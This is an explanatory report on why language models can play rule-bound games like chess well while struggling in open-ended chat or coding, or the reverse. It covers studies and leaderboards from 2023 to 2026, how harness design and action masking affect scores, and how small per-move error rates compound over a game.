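# Gaps between game play and open-ended chat in language models: evidence, explanations and what they mean for evaluation

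## What the comparison between games and conversation involves

People use large language models for conversation and programming, and researchers also test them on games, above all chess. Skill in one of these areas is a poor guide to skill in another. In September 2023 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who calls himself a casual chess player, reported in *Playing chess with large language models* that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a cheap text-completion model from OpenAI, could beat him. GPT-4, OpenAI's much stronger model for conversation and code, could not finish a game against him without making illegal moves. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) described models close to expert level in mathematics and coding, many of which could not reliably beat an opponent that picked its moves at random.

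This is usually called *jaggedness*, meaning that a model's abilities are uneven across tasks when compared with the pattern of human abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, treats it as a general trait of current systems and a reason to distrust any single measure of capability.

### How the models work

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to make these predictions on a vast body of text. This stage is called *pre-training*, and it produces a *base model*. A model's *training distribution* is the range of texts and tasks in its training and how often each appears.

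Chess fits into this scheme because people record games as text. The standard format, PGN (Portable Game Notation), gives the players' names, the result and often the players' ratings, then lists the moves, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Carlini wrote a PGN header for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, added the moves so far, and took the text the model produced next as its move.

That procedure does not require the model to win. Carlini tested the model on the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move, and the model brought its own king out in reply. This is a terrible move but a good prediction, since people who face the Bongcloud tend to play along. He also gave the model puzzle positions, preceded either by the moves of the real game or by an absurd but legal sequence that led to the same board. It did about half as well after the absurd sequence.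 Carlini suggested that the model may have treated the players as beginners and continued accordingly, or that the strange history may have disrupted its internal record of where the pieces stood. His test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Post-training* is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely. The score may reflect human preferences, or it may be a *checkable reward*, which a program can compute, for example by checking whether the model won a game or passed a test.

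A *completion model* here means a language model used to continue a given text, with no division into user and assistant turns. A *chat model* is further trained to answer as an assistant in a dialogue with marked turns. A *reasoning model* is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. All three can come from the same base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained one base model into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first.

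Completion models and chat models overlap more than their names suggest. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is called a completion model because of how people use it, but it has also been instruction-tuned. OpenAI's model page, *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*, lists it as compatible only with the older Completions interface, which takes a single free-form string. Olmo 3's developers added instruction data and reasoning traces before post-training began, so even their base model was trained on some of the kinds of data used to make chat models. The interfaces also overlap. OpenAI's documentation notes that a chat request with one user message can do the work of a completion prompt, and that a completion prompt can spell out a dialogue. Comparisons between completion and chat models therefore usually change both the training and the prompt format, and separating their effects takes extra work.

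### The harness

A model on its own only emits text, so it needs a *harness* to play a game or repair a program. The harness is the software around the model in a test, including prompts, tools, memory, retries and the description of the game state. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, from the agent harness, which lets the model act. A test of an agent measures the model and its agent harness together.

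LLM CHESS illustrates how many choices go into designing a harness. At each step, the model can request a picture of the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It gets no record of earlier moves. It has three attempts to produce a valid action at each step and ten steps to make its move, and it loses the game if it runs out of either. A model can therefore lose because it played badly or because it failed to follow the protocol. A stricter harness that ended the game at the first illegal move would produce different scores from the same model. This is why the *legal-move rate*, the share of a model's proposed moves that the rules allow, normally counts only first attempts.

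*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A carelessly built harness elicits poorly, so the score understates the model's ability.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If a player has rating R, the expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

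Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. Kolasani and colleagues rated OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its low reasoning setting, at 758, and they give 611 as the average for Chess.com users. The exponent is (611 − 758)/400, or about −0.37. Ten to that power is 0.43, and 1/1.43 is 0.70, so o3 should score about 70 points against the average user over 100 games. A player who chooses legal moves at random is rated −122 on the same scale and should score one or two.

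The 758 rating is an indirect estimate, because o3 played a chess engine called Dragon rather than people. Dragon was set to several strengths, each with an approximate Chess.com rating. The researchers calculated the rating at which o3's expected total score would equal the points it actually won, then added 35 points because o3 always played Black. If the engine's ratings are wrong, o3's estimated rating is wrong too.

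Chess ratings from different organizations cannot be compared directly. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that the international federation FIDE uses Elo, Chess.com uses a later method called Glicko-1, and Lichess, a free chess site, uses Glicko-2. Even if they all used the same formula, ratings would be comparable only within one pool of players. The median player on Lichess is rated near 1500, while the average on Chess.com is 611, so a "1500 player" may be ordinary on one site and strong on the other. The same problem applies to tests of language models. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) ranks gemini-3.1-pro-preview first in July 2026 with a rating of 1149, but this can be compared with o3's 758 on a different test only if both tests tie their scales to the same opponents.

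### A game beside a conversation

Chess and open conversation differ in at least five ways that could affect a model's performance.

| Feature | Chess | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rules | Complete, fixed, and simple enough for a program to enforce | Loose norms of talk, plus whatever the user and the developer ask for |
| Allowed actions | 20 for White's first move, later usually a few dozen | Any text at all |
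| Visible state | The position and a few facts such as castling rights | The transcript; the user's aims and knowledge stay mostly hidden |
| Length | Ends by rule | Ends when somebody stops |
| Who decides success | The rules | The user or a judge, and judges disagree |

A player's or model's *action space* is the set of actions open to it at a given step. The small numbers in the table describe what the game allows, but a model answers in free text, and nothing in its output mechanism prevents it from naming an impossible move. A small action space is therefore little help to a model that doesn't keep to the legal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in a chess competition on the data-science site Kaggle.

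A large action space does not by itself make a task hard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but a great many of the rest would be perfectly adequate replies to a given question, whereas a chess position may have only one move that does not lose.

A person at the board can see the full state of a chess game, but the information a model gets depends on the harness. A PGN list contains only the moves, so the model has to work out where the pieces are now. A FEN string, a one-line code for a position, gives the placement directly and includes castling rights, which the default board picture in LLM CHESS leaves out. A conversation may also be far shorter than any serious game, with just one question and one answer, or it may go on for weeks. LLM CHESS stops games after 100 moves by each side and counts them as draws.

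The most fundamental of these differences is probably who decides success, and programming includes tasks on both sides. Anthropic's guide recommends automatic tests for coding agents, because code either passes or fails. For conversational agents, it combines a check on the outcome (did the customer get the refund?) with written criteria for qualities such as empathy and clarity, usually applied by another model. But the guide also suggests grading code quality beyond what the tests cover. A contest problem with a full set of tests is close to a game, while a request to "clean up this codebase" is closer to a conversation because somebody has to judge the result.

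The five features don't always occur together. In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) test models on dialogue games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain related words and the other guesses it. The rules are explicit and a program determines success, but players are free to compose their clues in ordinary sentences. Such games can help explain the gap. A model that did well at chess only because it had few moves to choose from should lose its advantage in Taboo, while one that did well because success was easy to check should keep some of it.

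### Four comparisons that look alike

A claim that a model is "better at games than at chat" can rest on any of four comparisons, and they support different conclusions.

Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scores 96.2 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 30.9 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Much of this gap comes from the difficulty of the tests rather than from the model being strong at mathematics and weak at recalling facts. All ten models that Ettinger and colleagues compare score between 26.7 and 37.2 on PopQA.

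Carlini's result compares two models on one task, so their scores share a unit and the ranking means that one model played better. The reason is unclear because the models differed in their training and probably also in their prompts, since the public could use GPT-4 only as a chat model.

Changing the format while keeping the model fixed gives better evidence about causes. Kolasani and colleagues had o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, play at its low reasoning setting against a random opponent. It scored 73.3% with the default board and 95.0% when the board was given as a FEN string. With the same change, xAI's Grok 3 Mini went from 61.7% to 63.3%. Each figure comes from 30 games, for which the standard error can be as large as eight or nine percentage points, so the Grok result is indistinguishable from no change. The o4-mini difference is large enough to take seriously, and it indicates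 that a model's score in one format can badly understate how well it does in another.

Other comparisons are between a model and people. In work that Schlangen and colleagues cite, human participants averaged 86.93 on a set of dialogue games, while o3-mini, the best model on their leaderboard at the time, averaged 82.23. The result depends on which people the model is compared with. o3 is nominally better than the average Chess.com user, but that average includes many beginners, and a decent club player would have had little trouble beating o3.

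### Finding a common scale

Taken literally, the claim that a model is better at chess than at chat has no meaning, because a chess rating and a share of favourable user votes have no common scale. Using the same rating formula for both does not create one. LM Arena, a site where users choose between the replies of competing models, publishes Elo-type ratings, but a model rated 1400 there and 1400 at chess has not shown equal skill at the two. Measuring each skill by its distance from random performance does not work either. A player who makes random chess moves has a definite rating, but a random conversationalist produces noise, and almost any model would beat that every time, so the distance has no finite value.

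The usual solution is to measure both abilities against human performance. If a model outplays 90% of some group of people at chess, and judges prefer its conversation to that of only 40% of the same group, it is better at chess than at chat relative to those people. That claim is clear and testable, but it depends heavily on the choice of group. People with chess ratings chose to take up the game and have practised it, whereas nearly everybody converses. If the group changes from rated players to all adults, many of whom barely know the rules, the model's standing at chess rises sharply even though its play hasn't changed. Any index of jaggedness that uses a human baseline also depends on which people are chosen.

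Performance in games and conversation can be compared without a common scale if two models rank in opposite orders on the two tasks. If model A beats model B at chess but B beats A in conversation, a single ability can't account for both rankings. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (A) and GPT-4 (B) appear to be such a pair. The comparison requires a fair test of each model on each task, and a chess prompt that suits one model may make the other play much worse.

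The question is why language models can be good at rule-bound games but bad at open-ended conversation and coding, or the reverse, and how much of the gap remains once the format and harness are fair to both kinds of task. An answer has to explain both patterns. If games are easier for language models because they have clear rules and few moves, that might explain why a completion model plays good chess and converses badly. It would not explain why other models write expert code but lose track of pieces in a chess game.

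## How well language models play chess, 2023 to 2026

### The completion model of September 2023

On 18 September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that the new model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess at about 1800 Elo. This surprised people, including Slatton, whose earlier GPT-4 chess bot had lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. He had hoped for about 1000 Elo from that bot, but describing the board in the prompt and letting GPT-4 reason in writing had not helped. He gave the new model only a PGN record made to look like a grandmaster game. The model beat level 4 of Stockfish, a free chess engine with adjustable strength, and lost respectably to level 5. He put those levels at 1700 and 2000 Elo.

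Slatton's evidence was a handful of games, but others quickly added more. One person who replied to him had run 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 or so moves were legal. Four days after Slatton's post, Carlini connected the model to a public Lichess account and saw no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. The closest case came after an opponent castled kingside, which PGN writes as "O-O". The model continued the text with "-O", which turned the opponent's move into queenside castling. The model was also uneven within chess. In Carlini's puzzle test, it solved a puzzle rated 2600 but missed others that he called trivial.

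*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) was the most thorough test of that year. Mathieu Acher, a software researcher with a budget of $100, collected more than 850 games by four OpenAI models. Most were against Stockfish at settings with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000, and an illegal move lost the game. He calculated each model's rating as FIDE does for a tournament, by adjusting the opponents' average rating according to the model's percentage score.

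| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| gpt-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | too few points to rate |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 98% | too few points to rate |

The 1696 rating includes games played at a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes the model pick less probable tokens more often. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was rated 1742, and at 0.8 it was rated 1519. Acher's final estimate was 1750, give or take 50. GPT-4's rating of 1305 is much less certain because it scored only 4.5 points in 94 games.

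Only six of the 70 games behind the 16% figure, or 1.4% of all games, ended with a chess move that the position did not allow, such as moving a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. In 53 of the 70, the model wrote "1-0" or the start of it instead of a move. That is how PGN records a win for White, and the model had Black in nearly all these games. Acher had Stockfish evaluate 48 of the positions. It found a forced mate in 19 and a large advantage in another 25, so in all but four the text amounted to a sensible resignation. His prompt may have encouraged the model to write "1-0", because its header already gave that as the result. Six more games ended with a pawn promotion that didn't name the new piece, and five with the opening bracket of a PGN comment.

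Nearly all of GPT-4's errors, by contrast, were ordinary-looking moves that were illegal in the position. This was after Acher had automatically repaired its unfinished promotions, which he did not do for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The error rate per move was 0.3% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and 0.66% for GPT-4. Even at the lower rate, a player would make at least one error in about one in seven fifty-move games.

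Acher also tested whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could cope with unfamiliar positions. He started 73 games with ten random moves, which quickly lead to positions not found in published games, and the model made an illegal move in only two of them. This is strong evidence that it was not replaying memorised games. Changing the names, ratings and event in the PGN header made no clear difference (1752 against 1742), so the model's performance did not depend on seeing the names of famous players.

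Acher read his results as the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at a well-defined problem, but they don't establish that because, as in Carlini's comparison, both the training and the prompt differed. The chat models received the moves as a series of messages instead of a PGN text. The failure of text-davinci-003 also counts against any simple version of the claim, because it was a completion model and could hardly finish a game. Chat models also had some ability at chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post, put ChatGPT at around 1000 Elo with a suitable prompt and reported consistently legal play for the first 20 to 30 moves.

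### A wider survey in November 2024

All of Acher's models came from OpenAI. In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger dynomight matched 13 models, including open ones from several companies, against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Every model got the same prompt, which told it to be a chess grandmaster and choose the next move in standard notation (Hackaday, *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models*). The only model that did well was again gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Llama-3.2-3b, a small open model from Meta, lost all 50 of its games (Dataconomy, 2024). The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did only slightly better, with or without instruction tuning, and Qwen-2.5-72b and command-r-v01 also played badly.

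Dynomight set up the games so that these models could not lose by making illegal moves. For the open models, the software blocked any output that was not a legal move. For OpenAI's models, it asked up to ten times for a legal move and, if it got none, played one at random. The survey therefore measured how well the models chose among legal moves, and most chose very badly. The results are of little use for comparing the losing models, because a weak player and a much weaker one both score zero against an opponent that is too strong for them.

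The survey also weakened the case that chat training was to blame. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum post about the results, notes that other model families had nothing like the gap between OpenAI's base and chat models. After the 2023 news, the poster had assumed that base models in general played decent chess, but in the survey they did not.

### Kaggle Game Arena

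Chess between language models reached a larger audience in 2025, when Kaggle, which Google owns, launched its Game Arena with a knockout chess contest from 5 to 7 August. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists eight entrants: o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude 4 Opus, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi k2. The organisers used preliminary matches to seed them.

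The rules were stricter than dynomight's. The models received text only, with no chess engine and no list of legal moves, and had up to 60 minutes per move (Jacobs, *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*). Each match was the best of four games. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts (Pinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*).

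All four quarter-finals ended 4–0. Kimi k2 lost every game to o3 by running out of attempts, all within eight moves. Pinhata observed that Kimi k2 played well while it was following known openings. Once it left them, it sometimes misplaced pieces and sometimes had them on the right squares but moved them wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro against Claude 4 Opus was the only quarter-final in which more games ended in checkmate than in forfeits. In the semi-finals, o3 beat o4-mini 4–0 and Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on tiebreaks. o3 then beat Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 had a perfect score for the whole event.

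The play in the final was poor despite the perfect score. In one game, o3 left its queen to be captured on move 12, and Grok 4 lost its own queen four moves later. Grok lost its queen repeatedly across the match, according to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. Luke McShane (2025), in the Spectator column *LLM chess*, called the general quality of play woeful but a huge step forward from two years earlier, since most games now ended in checkmate.

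The knockout's eight short matches were too few to rank eight models reliably. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes the knockout as a show and an all-play-all contest, run behind the scenes, as the basis for the official ranking. That contest used more than 40 matches for each pair of models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gives the resulting rating estimates on a human scale as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4.

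By 2 February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the lead in chess. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that they had the two highest ratings, well above the Gemini 2.5 generation, and announced a match between them for 4 February. The two models also led a new ranking in Werewolf, a hidden-role game played entirely through conversation. Google runs the arena and makes both models, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

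### The Lichess-scale leaderboard in November 2026

ChessBenchLLM, a public leaderboard, rates models on approximately the scale Lichess uses for slow games. In mid-November 2026 it rated Gemini 3 Pro at 1963 and Gemini 3 Flash at 1866, each at its best setting. No other model released before February 2026 was rated as high.

At each turn, ChessBenchLLM gives the model the position as a FEN string and as a board drawn in text characters, along with the moves so far, the opponent's last move and any reasoning the model wrote earlier. The model must name a start square and an end square, as in "e2e4". If the move is illegal, the model gets one warning and a second attempt, and another illegal move loses the game. The models also play opponents with fixed ratings, to tie the models' ratings to human play. These opponents include versions of Maia, a neural network trained to play like people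 of a given strength, and a stronger engine called Eubos.

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-4-carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| gpt-6-astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| claude-fable-5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
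| gpt-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 501 | 359 to 643 | 55 | 96.8% |
| Random player | – | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| gpt-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Nov 2022 | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |

The words in brackets are settings for how much a reasoning model thinks before it moves. The best models now play considerably better than the typical Lichess user, whose rating is near 1500. By the leaderboard's estimate, a rating of 2243 corresponds to about 2130 on FIDE's scale, the level of a strong club player. It is less certain which model is best. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released nine months before gemini-4-carbon, has a rating of 2178 from 18 games, and the two models' intervals almost coincide. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro won six games in a row by checkmate against the strongest Maia without making an illegal move, according to ChessBenchLLM's game log.

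The old completion model still has the highest ChessBenchLLM rating, 1643, of any model that answers without reasoning first. The next entry marked as playing without thinking is gpt-5.2, which is two years newer and rated 645. The older model's legal-move rate of 99.6% is close to the figures from 2023. Its rating is lower than the 1750 to 1800 of the early tests, but those used another scale, so the difference doesn't show a decline. Its 118 games may provide less information than 118 different games would. According to the log for 22 April 2026, it drew three times with White against the same Maia, each time by repetition after 45 moves. ChessBenchLLM lists these as separate games, but they look like one game played three times.

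Ratings near the bottom of the table need more careful interpretation. The leaderboard fixes the random player's rating at 400, the lowest Lichess allows, but lets models fall below that to distinguish between very weak ones. A model rates below the random player mainly because it names illegal moves. The random player has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, and most of those wins were probably forfeits, since random moves seldom produce checkmate.

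GPT-4's rating of 6 is also hard to reconcile with Acher's results. The rating implies that GPT-4 would score about 9% of the points against a random player, but it scored 69% in Acher's tests, even with every illegal move counted as a loss. Either the bottom of the rating scale is distorted or GPT-4 was much better at continuing moves in game notation than at naming squares.

### Thinking, new releases and coding skill

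Many of the reasoning models on the leaderboard also appear with their thinking turned off. The table gives ratings for OpenAI's successive releases and one Anthropic model, with the 95% interval and number of games in brackets.

| Model | Released | Thinking, high setting | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 1430 (1277 to 1582; 39) | 487 (373 to 600; 59) |
| gpt-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 1072 (882 to 1261; 62) | 645 (534 to 757; 68) |
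| gpt-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 1148 (956 to 1339; 30) | 172 (−110 to 455; 8) |
| gpt-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 378 (258 to 498; 38) | 103 (−90 to 295; 20) |
| gpt-5.6-sol | Jul 2026 | 1587 (1416 to 1758; 23) | not listed |
| claude-opus-4.5 | Nov 2025 | 1010 (657 to 1364; 17) | 175 (26 to 324; 30) |

Thinking raised gpt-5.2's rating by 427 points and claude-opus-4.5's by 835, and the intervals don't overlap in either case. These comparisons are good evidence about the effect of thinking because the model and the rules stay the same. The amount of thinking can matter just as much. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at its medium setting and 1963 at high, where a game costs about eight times as much to run. But thinking doesn't guarantee good chess. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, is rated only 148 after 83 games.

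The ratings also rise and fall sharply between releases. At the high setting, gpt-5.5 was 770 points below gpt-5.4, which had come out a month before, and gpt-5.6-sol was 1,209 points above gpt-5.5. An unlucky run of games can't explain changes that large. The other settings of gpt-5.5 had similarly low ratings, between 464 and 523 from another 143 games. Models released together can also differ widely. At the high setting, gpt-5.6-terra is rated 506, far below its sibling gpt-5.6-sol.

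Something other than general ability must be affecting these ratings, because nobody thinks OpenAI's models became far less capable in April 2026 and recovered by July. gpt-5.5 was a strong coding model, but at its highest setting it was rated 501, with an interval that includes the random player's 400. Each of its games at that setting cost at least $4.20, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays far better for about four cents a game. kat-coder-pro, a model specialised for programming, is rated lower still, at −222 from 26 games. The exact placing of gpt-5.5 is uncertain, though, because a model's results can vary with the prompt format and the service that runs it, as ChessBenchLLM acknowledges.

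### Explanations that remain open

When dynomight published the 2024 survey, the blogger offered four explanations for the success of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct:

- Large base models can play chess, and instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained this model on more chess games than the others.
- Some versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind all these models, are better suited to chess.
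- Different types of training data compete, so that chess gets crowded out when a model has to learn a great deal else.

Instruction tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was also instruction-tuned and other companies' base models played badly. Training for dialogue in particular could still make models play worse. Explanations based on training data are plausible but hard to check from outside, because OpenAI has not said how much chess was in the model's training data. One reply to Slatton pointed out that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier, but this shows only that chess had come to the company's attention. Elon Musk, however, said that xAI had spent almost no effort on chess before Grok 4 reached the Kaggle final. If that is true, a company can produce a model that beats most of its rivals at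 chess without aiming to, although those rivals were weak.

The games make it very unlikely that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine, as some of dynomight's readers suspected. An engine would not capture its own pawns, answer a joke opening with the same opening, or play half as well when the same position arose from a strange sequence of moves. Nor would its strength fall by more than 200 points with the sampling temperature. All of this behavior fits a model that predicts the text of human games.

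The prompt is another possible explanation. Slatton's and Acher's successes came from prompting with a bare game record, while their chat models were given a different kind of prompt. A week after the survey, dynomight proposed that recasting the task as a conversation was a large part of the problem. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that better prompts improved the play of GPT-4o, a later chat model.

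None of these explanations was designed for the reasoning models of 2026, which write out an analysis before they move. Comparisons with thinking turned off show that this analysis helps, but they do not explain why gpt-5.5 gained so little from it. OpenAI may have changed the mix of tasks in its reinforcement learning between releases, or gpt-5.5 may have handled the leaderboard's prompt unusually badly. Running gpt-5.4, gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol on the same positions in several formats would help to separate the two, because gpt-5.5's weakness should shrink when the format changes if the prompt caused it, but not if the model lost chess skill.

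## How a small set of legal actions helps a model

Most of dynomight's explanations concerned particular models and how companies trained them. A more general explanation is that chess offers few legal actions. A typical position allows only a few dozen moves, and a program can list them all, which nobody can do for the possible replies in an open conversation. In chess, the harness can block every illegal move, print the legal ones in the prompt, or reject an illegal answer and ask again. The model then only has to rank good moves above bad ones, and with so few candidates even a rough ranking might be enough.

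### Counting the choices

Picking one of N equally likely options takes log2(N) bits of information. This gives a rough comparison between a chess move and a reply of 200 tokens:

one move out of 30: log2(30) ≈ 4.9 bits

200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000: 200 × log2(100,000) ≈ 200 × 16.6 ≈ 3,300 bits

The second figure is an upper bound. It would be right if all 100,000 tokens were equally likely at every step, but after "Once upon a" a model gives nearly all the probability to one token. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this effect with a *branching factor*, the effective number of possible next tokens. A branching factor of B amounts to log2(B) bits per token. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), post-training for helpfulness and safety typically divides the branching factor by two to five, and can cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. Over 200 tokens,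 a constant branching factor of 12 would give about 720 bits, and 1.2 would give about 53. The branching factor varies within real replies, but both totals are far below 3,300 bits.

The chess figure is also a maximum, and it covers a single move. Forty moves allow up to 196 bits of choice, so a whole game may involve more choice than a chat model's reply. Much of the difference between 5 and 3,300 bits comes from comparing one move with a complete reply.

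Bits also measure how many options there are, not how many of them would be good enough. The more useful property of the 30 chess moves is that a program can list them and reject any other move.

### Blocking illegal moves

The strictest way to enforce the list is *action masking*, a common technique in game-playing systems. It gives illegal actions a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one again. If p(a) is the model's probability for action a, then

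p_masked(a) = p(a) / (sum of p over all legal actions), if a is legal

p_masked(a) = 0, if a is illegal

The software replaces the model's raw score for each illegal action with a large negative number before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of choosing an illegal action is virtually zero (*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2020).

Suppose a model ranks three chess moves and puts Nxe5 first, but no knight can reach e5. Of the two legal moves, Qd2 is good and Nb1 is poor.

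| Move | Legal | Before masking | Mask on whole moves | Mask on one token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nxe5 | no | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Qd2 | yes | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Nb1 | yes | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

With a mask on whole moves, Qd2 gets 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and Nb1 gets 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. Qd2 is still five-thirds as likely as Nb1, as it was before masking. Such a mask never changes the order in which a model ranks the legal moves.

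The last column shows a problem that arises because language models write a move in several tokens. Suppose the first token is the letter of the piece. The model gives "N" a probability of 0.75, mostly from the illegal move Nxe5, and the mask has to allow "N" because a legal knight move exists. The only legal continuation is then Nb1, so this poor move ends up three times as likely as the good one. Dynomight's survey blocked illegal output from the open models. If its software worked token by token, those models may have played somewhat worse than they would have if it had compared whole legal moves.

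Masking also affects what a system learns. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* proves that reinforcement learning does not adjust the score of a masked action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which applies masking to factory schedules, notes the odd result that training lowers the score of a legal action that turns out badly but leaves the scores of illegal actions unchanged. A chess model trained only with masking could therefore play legally without learning the rules, and might break them once the mask is removed.

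### How small error rates add up

Without a mask, a model has to find a legal move every time. If each move is legal with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of n legal moves in a row is r^n. For 40 moves:

0.996^40 ≈ 0.85

0.93^40 ≈ 0.05

In the 2026 games, 99.6% of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's moves were legal. At that rate, a model makes its first illegal move after about 250 moves on average, compared with about 14 at a rate of 93%. If the first illegal move ended the game, a model at 93% would get through only about one 40-move game in 20.

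When errors cluster, a model will finish somewhat more games than the formula predicts from its average rate. For example, a model that knows the openings but struggles afterwards will play some short games without errors and make many errors in some long ones.

Retries make a larger difference. With one second chance per move, the 93% model forfeits only if it fails twice, which has a probability of 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049. Its chance of completing 40 moves without forfeiting rises from 5% to 82%. This assumes that the two attempts are independent, but a model that has misplaced a bishop may well misplace it again. A legal-move rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a study of chess-trained language models, scores legality separately from move quality, and its ten-attempt tests count a failure only if all ten responses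 are invalid. A model with a 10% chance of naming a legal move on each independent attempt would pass such a test 65% of the time.

Strict rules can therefore hurt a model as well as help it. They make the options easy to list, but a single mistake can lose the game, whereas most conversations continue after a faulty sentence.

### Protocol errors in LLM CHESS

LLM CHESS shows how often models make mistakes even when they can request the full list of legal moves at any time, using one of three commands. Kolasani and colleagues first had each model play 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random, to find out which models could complete a game at all. A model could win only by checkmate.

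Of the 44 models that scored any points, the 29 without special training for reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games through instruction errors and won 0.7%. An instruction error means that the model ran out of turns or of attempts at a valid action. The 15 reasoning models lost 24.4% of their games this way and won 45.4%. Both groups' averages are too favourable because they leave out another 35 models that lost every game through instruction errors.

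Most of the errors had little to do with chess. Across 76 models, the software could not read about 123 replies per 1,000 moves as any of the three commands, compared with 75 illegal moves per 1,000. Many models could not keep to the three commands, even though three is a far smaller set of options than 30 moves.

The stronger reasoning models then played the Dragon engine, whose lowest level is rated about 250 and whose rating rises by 125 with each level. o3's rating of 758 fits its scores poorly. It took 81.8% of the points against the 250 level and 71.9% against the 750 level, where the Elo formula, corrected for playing Black, predicts about 94% and 46%. Its score changed little across the first five levels but was only 3% against the 1375 level. Perhaps o3 spoiled a fixed share of its games regardless of the opponent, or perhaps Dragon's lower levels are closer in strength than their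 ratings suggest.

Kolasani and colleagues then changed the harness one piece at a time for two reasoning models, both at low reasoning settings. Each figure is the percentage of points a model won against the random opponent over 30 games.

| Harness | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
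| Both in the prompt, only `make_move` left | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board as FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board as FEN, no legal-move list | 36.7 | 86.7 |

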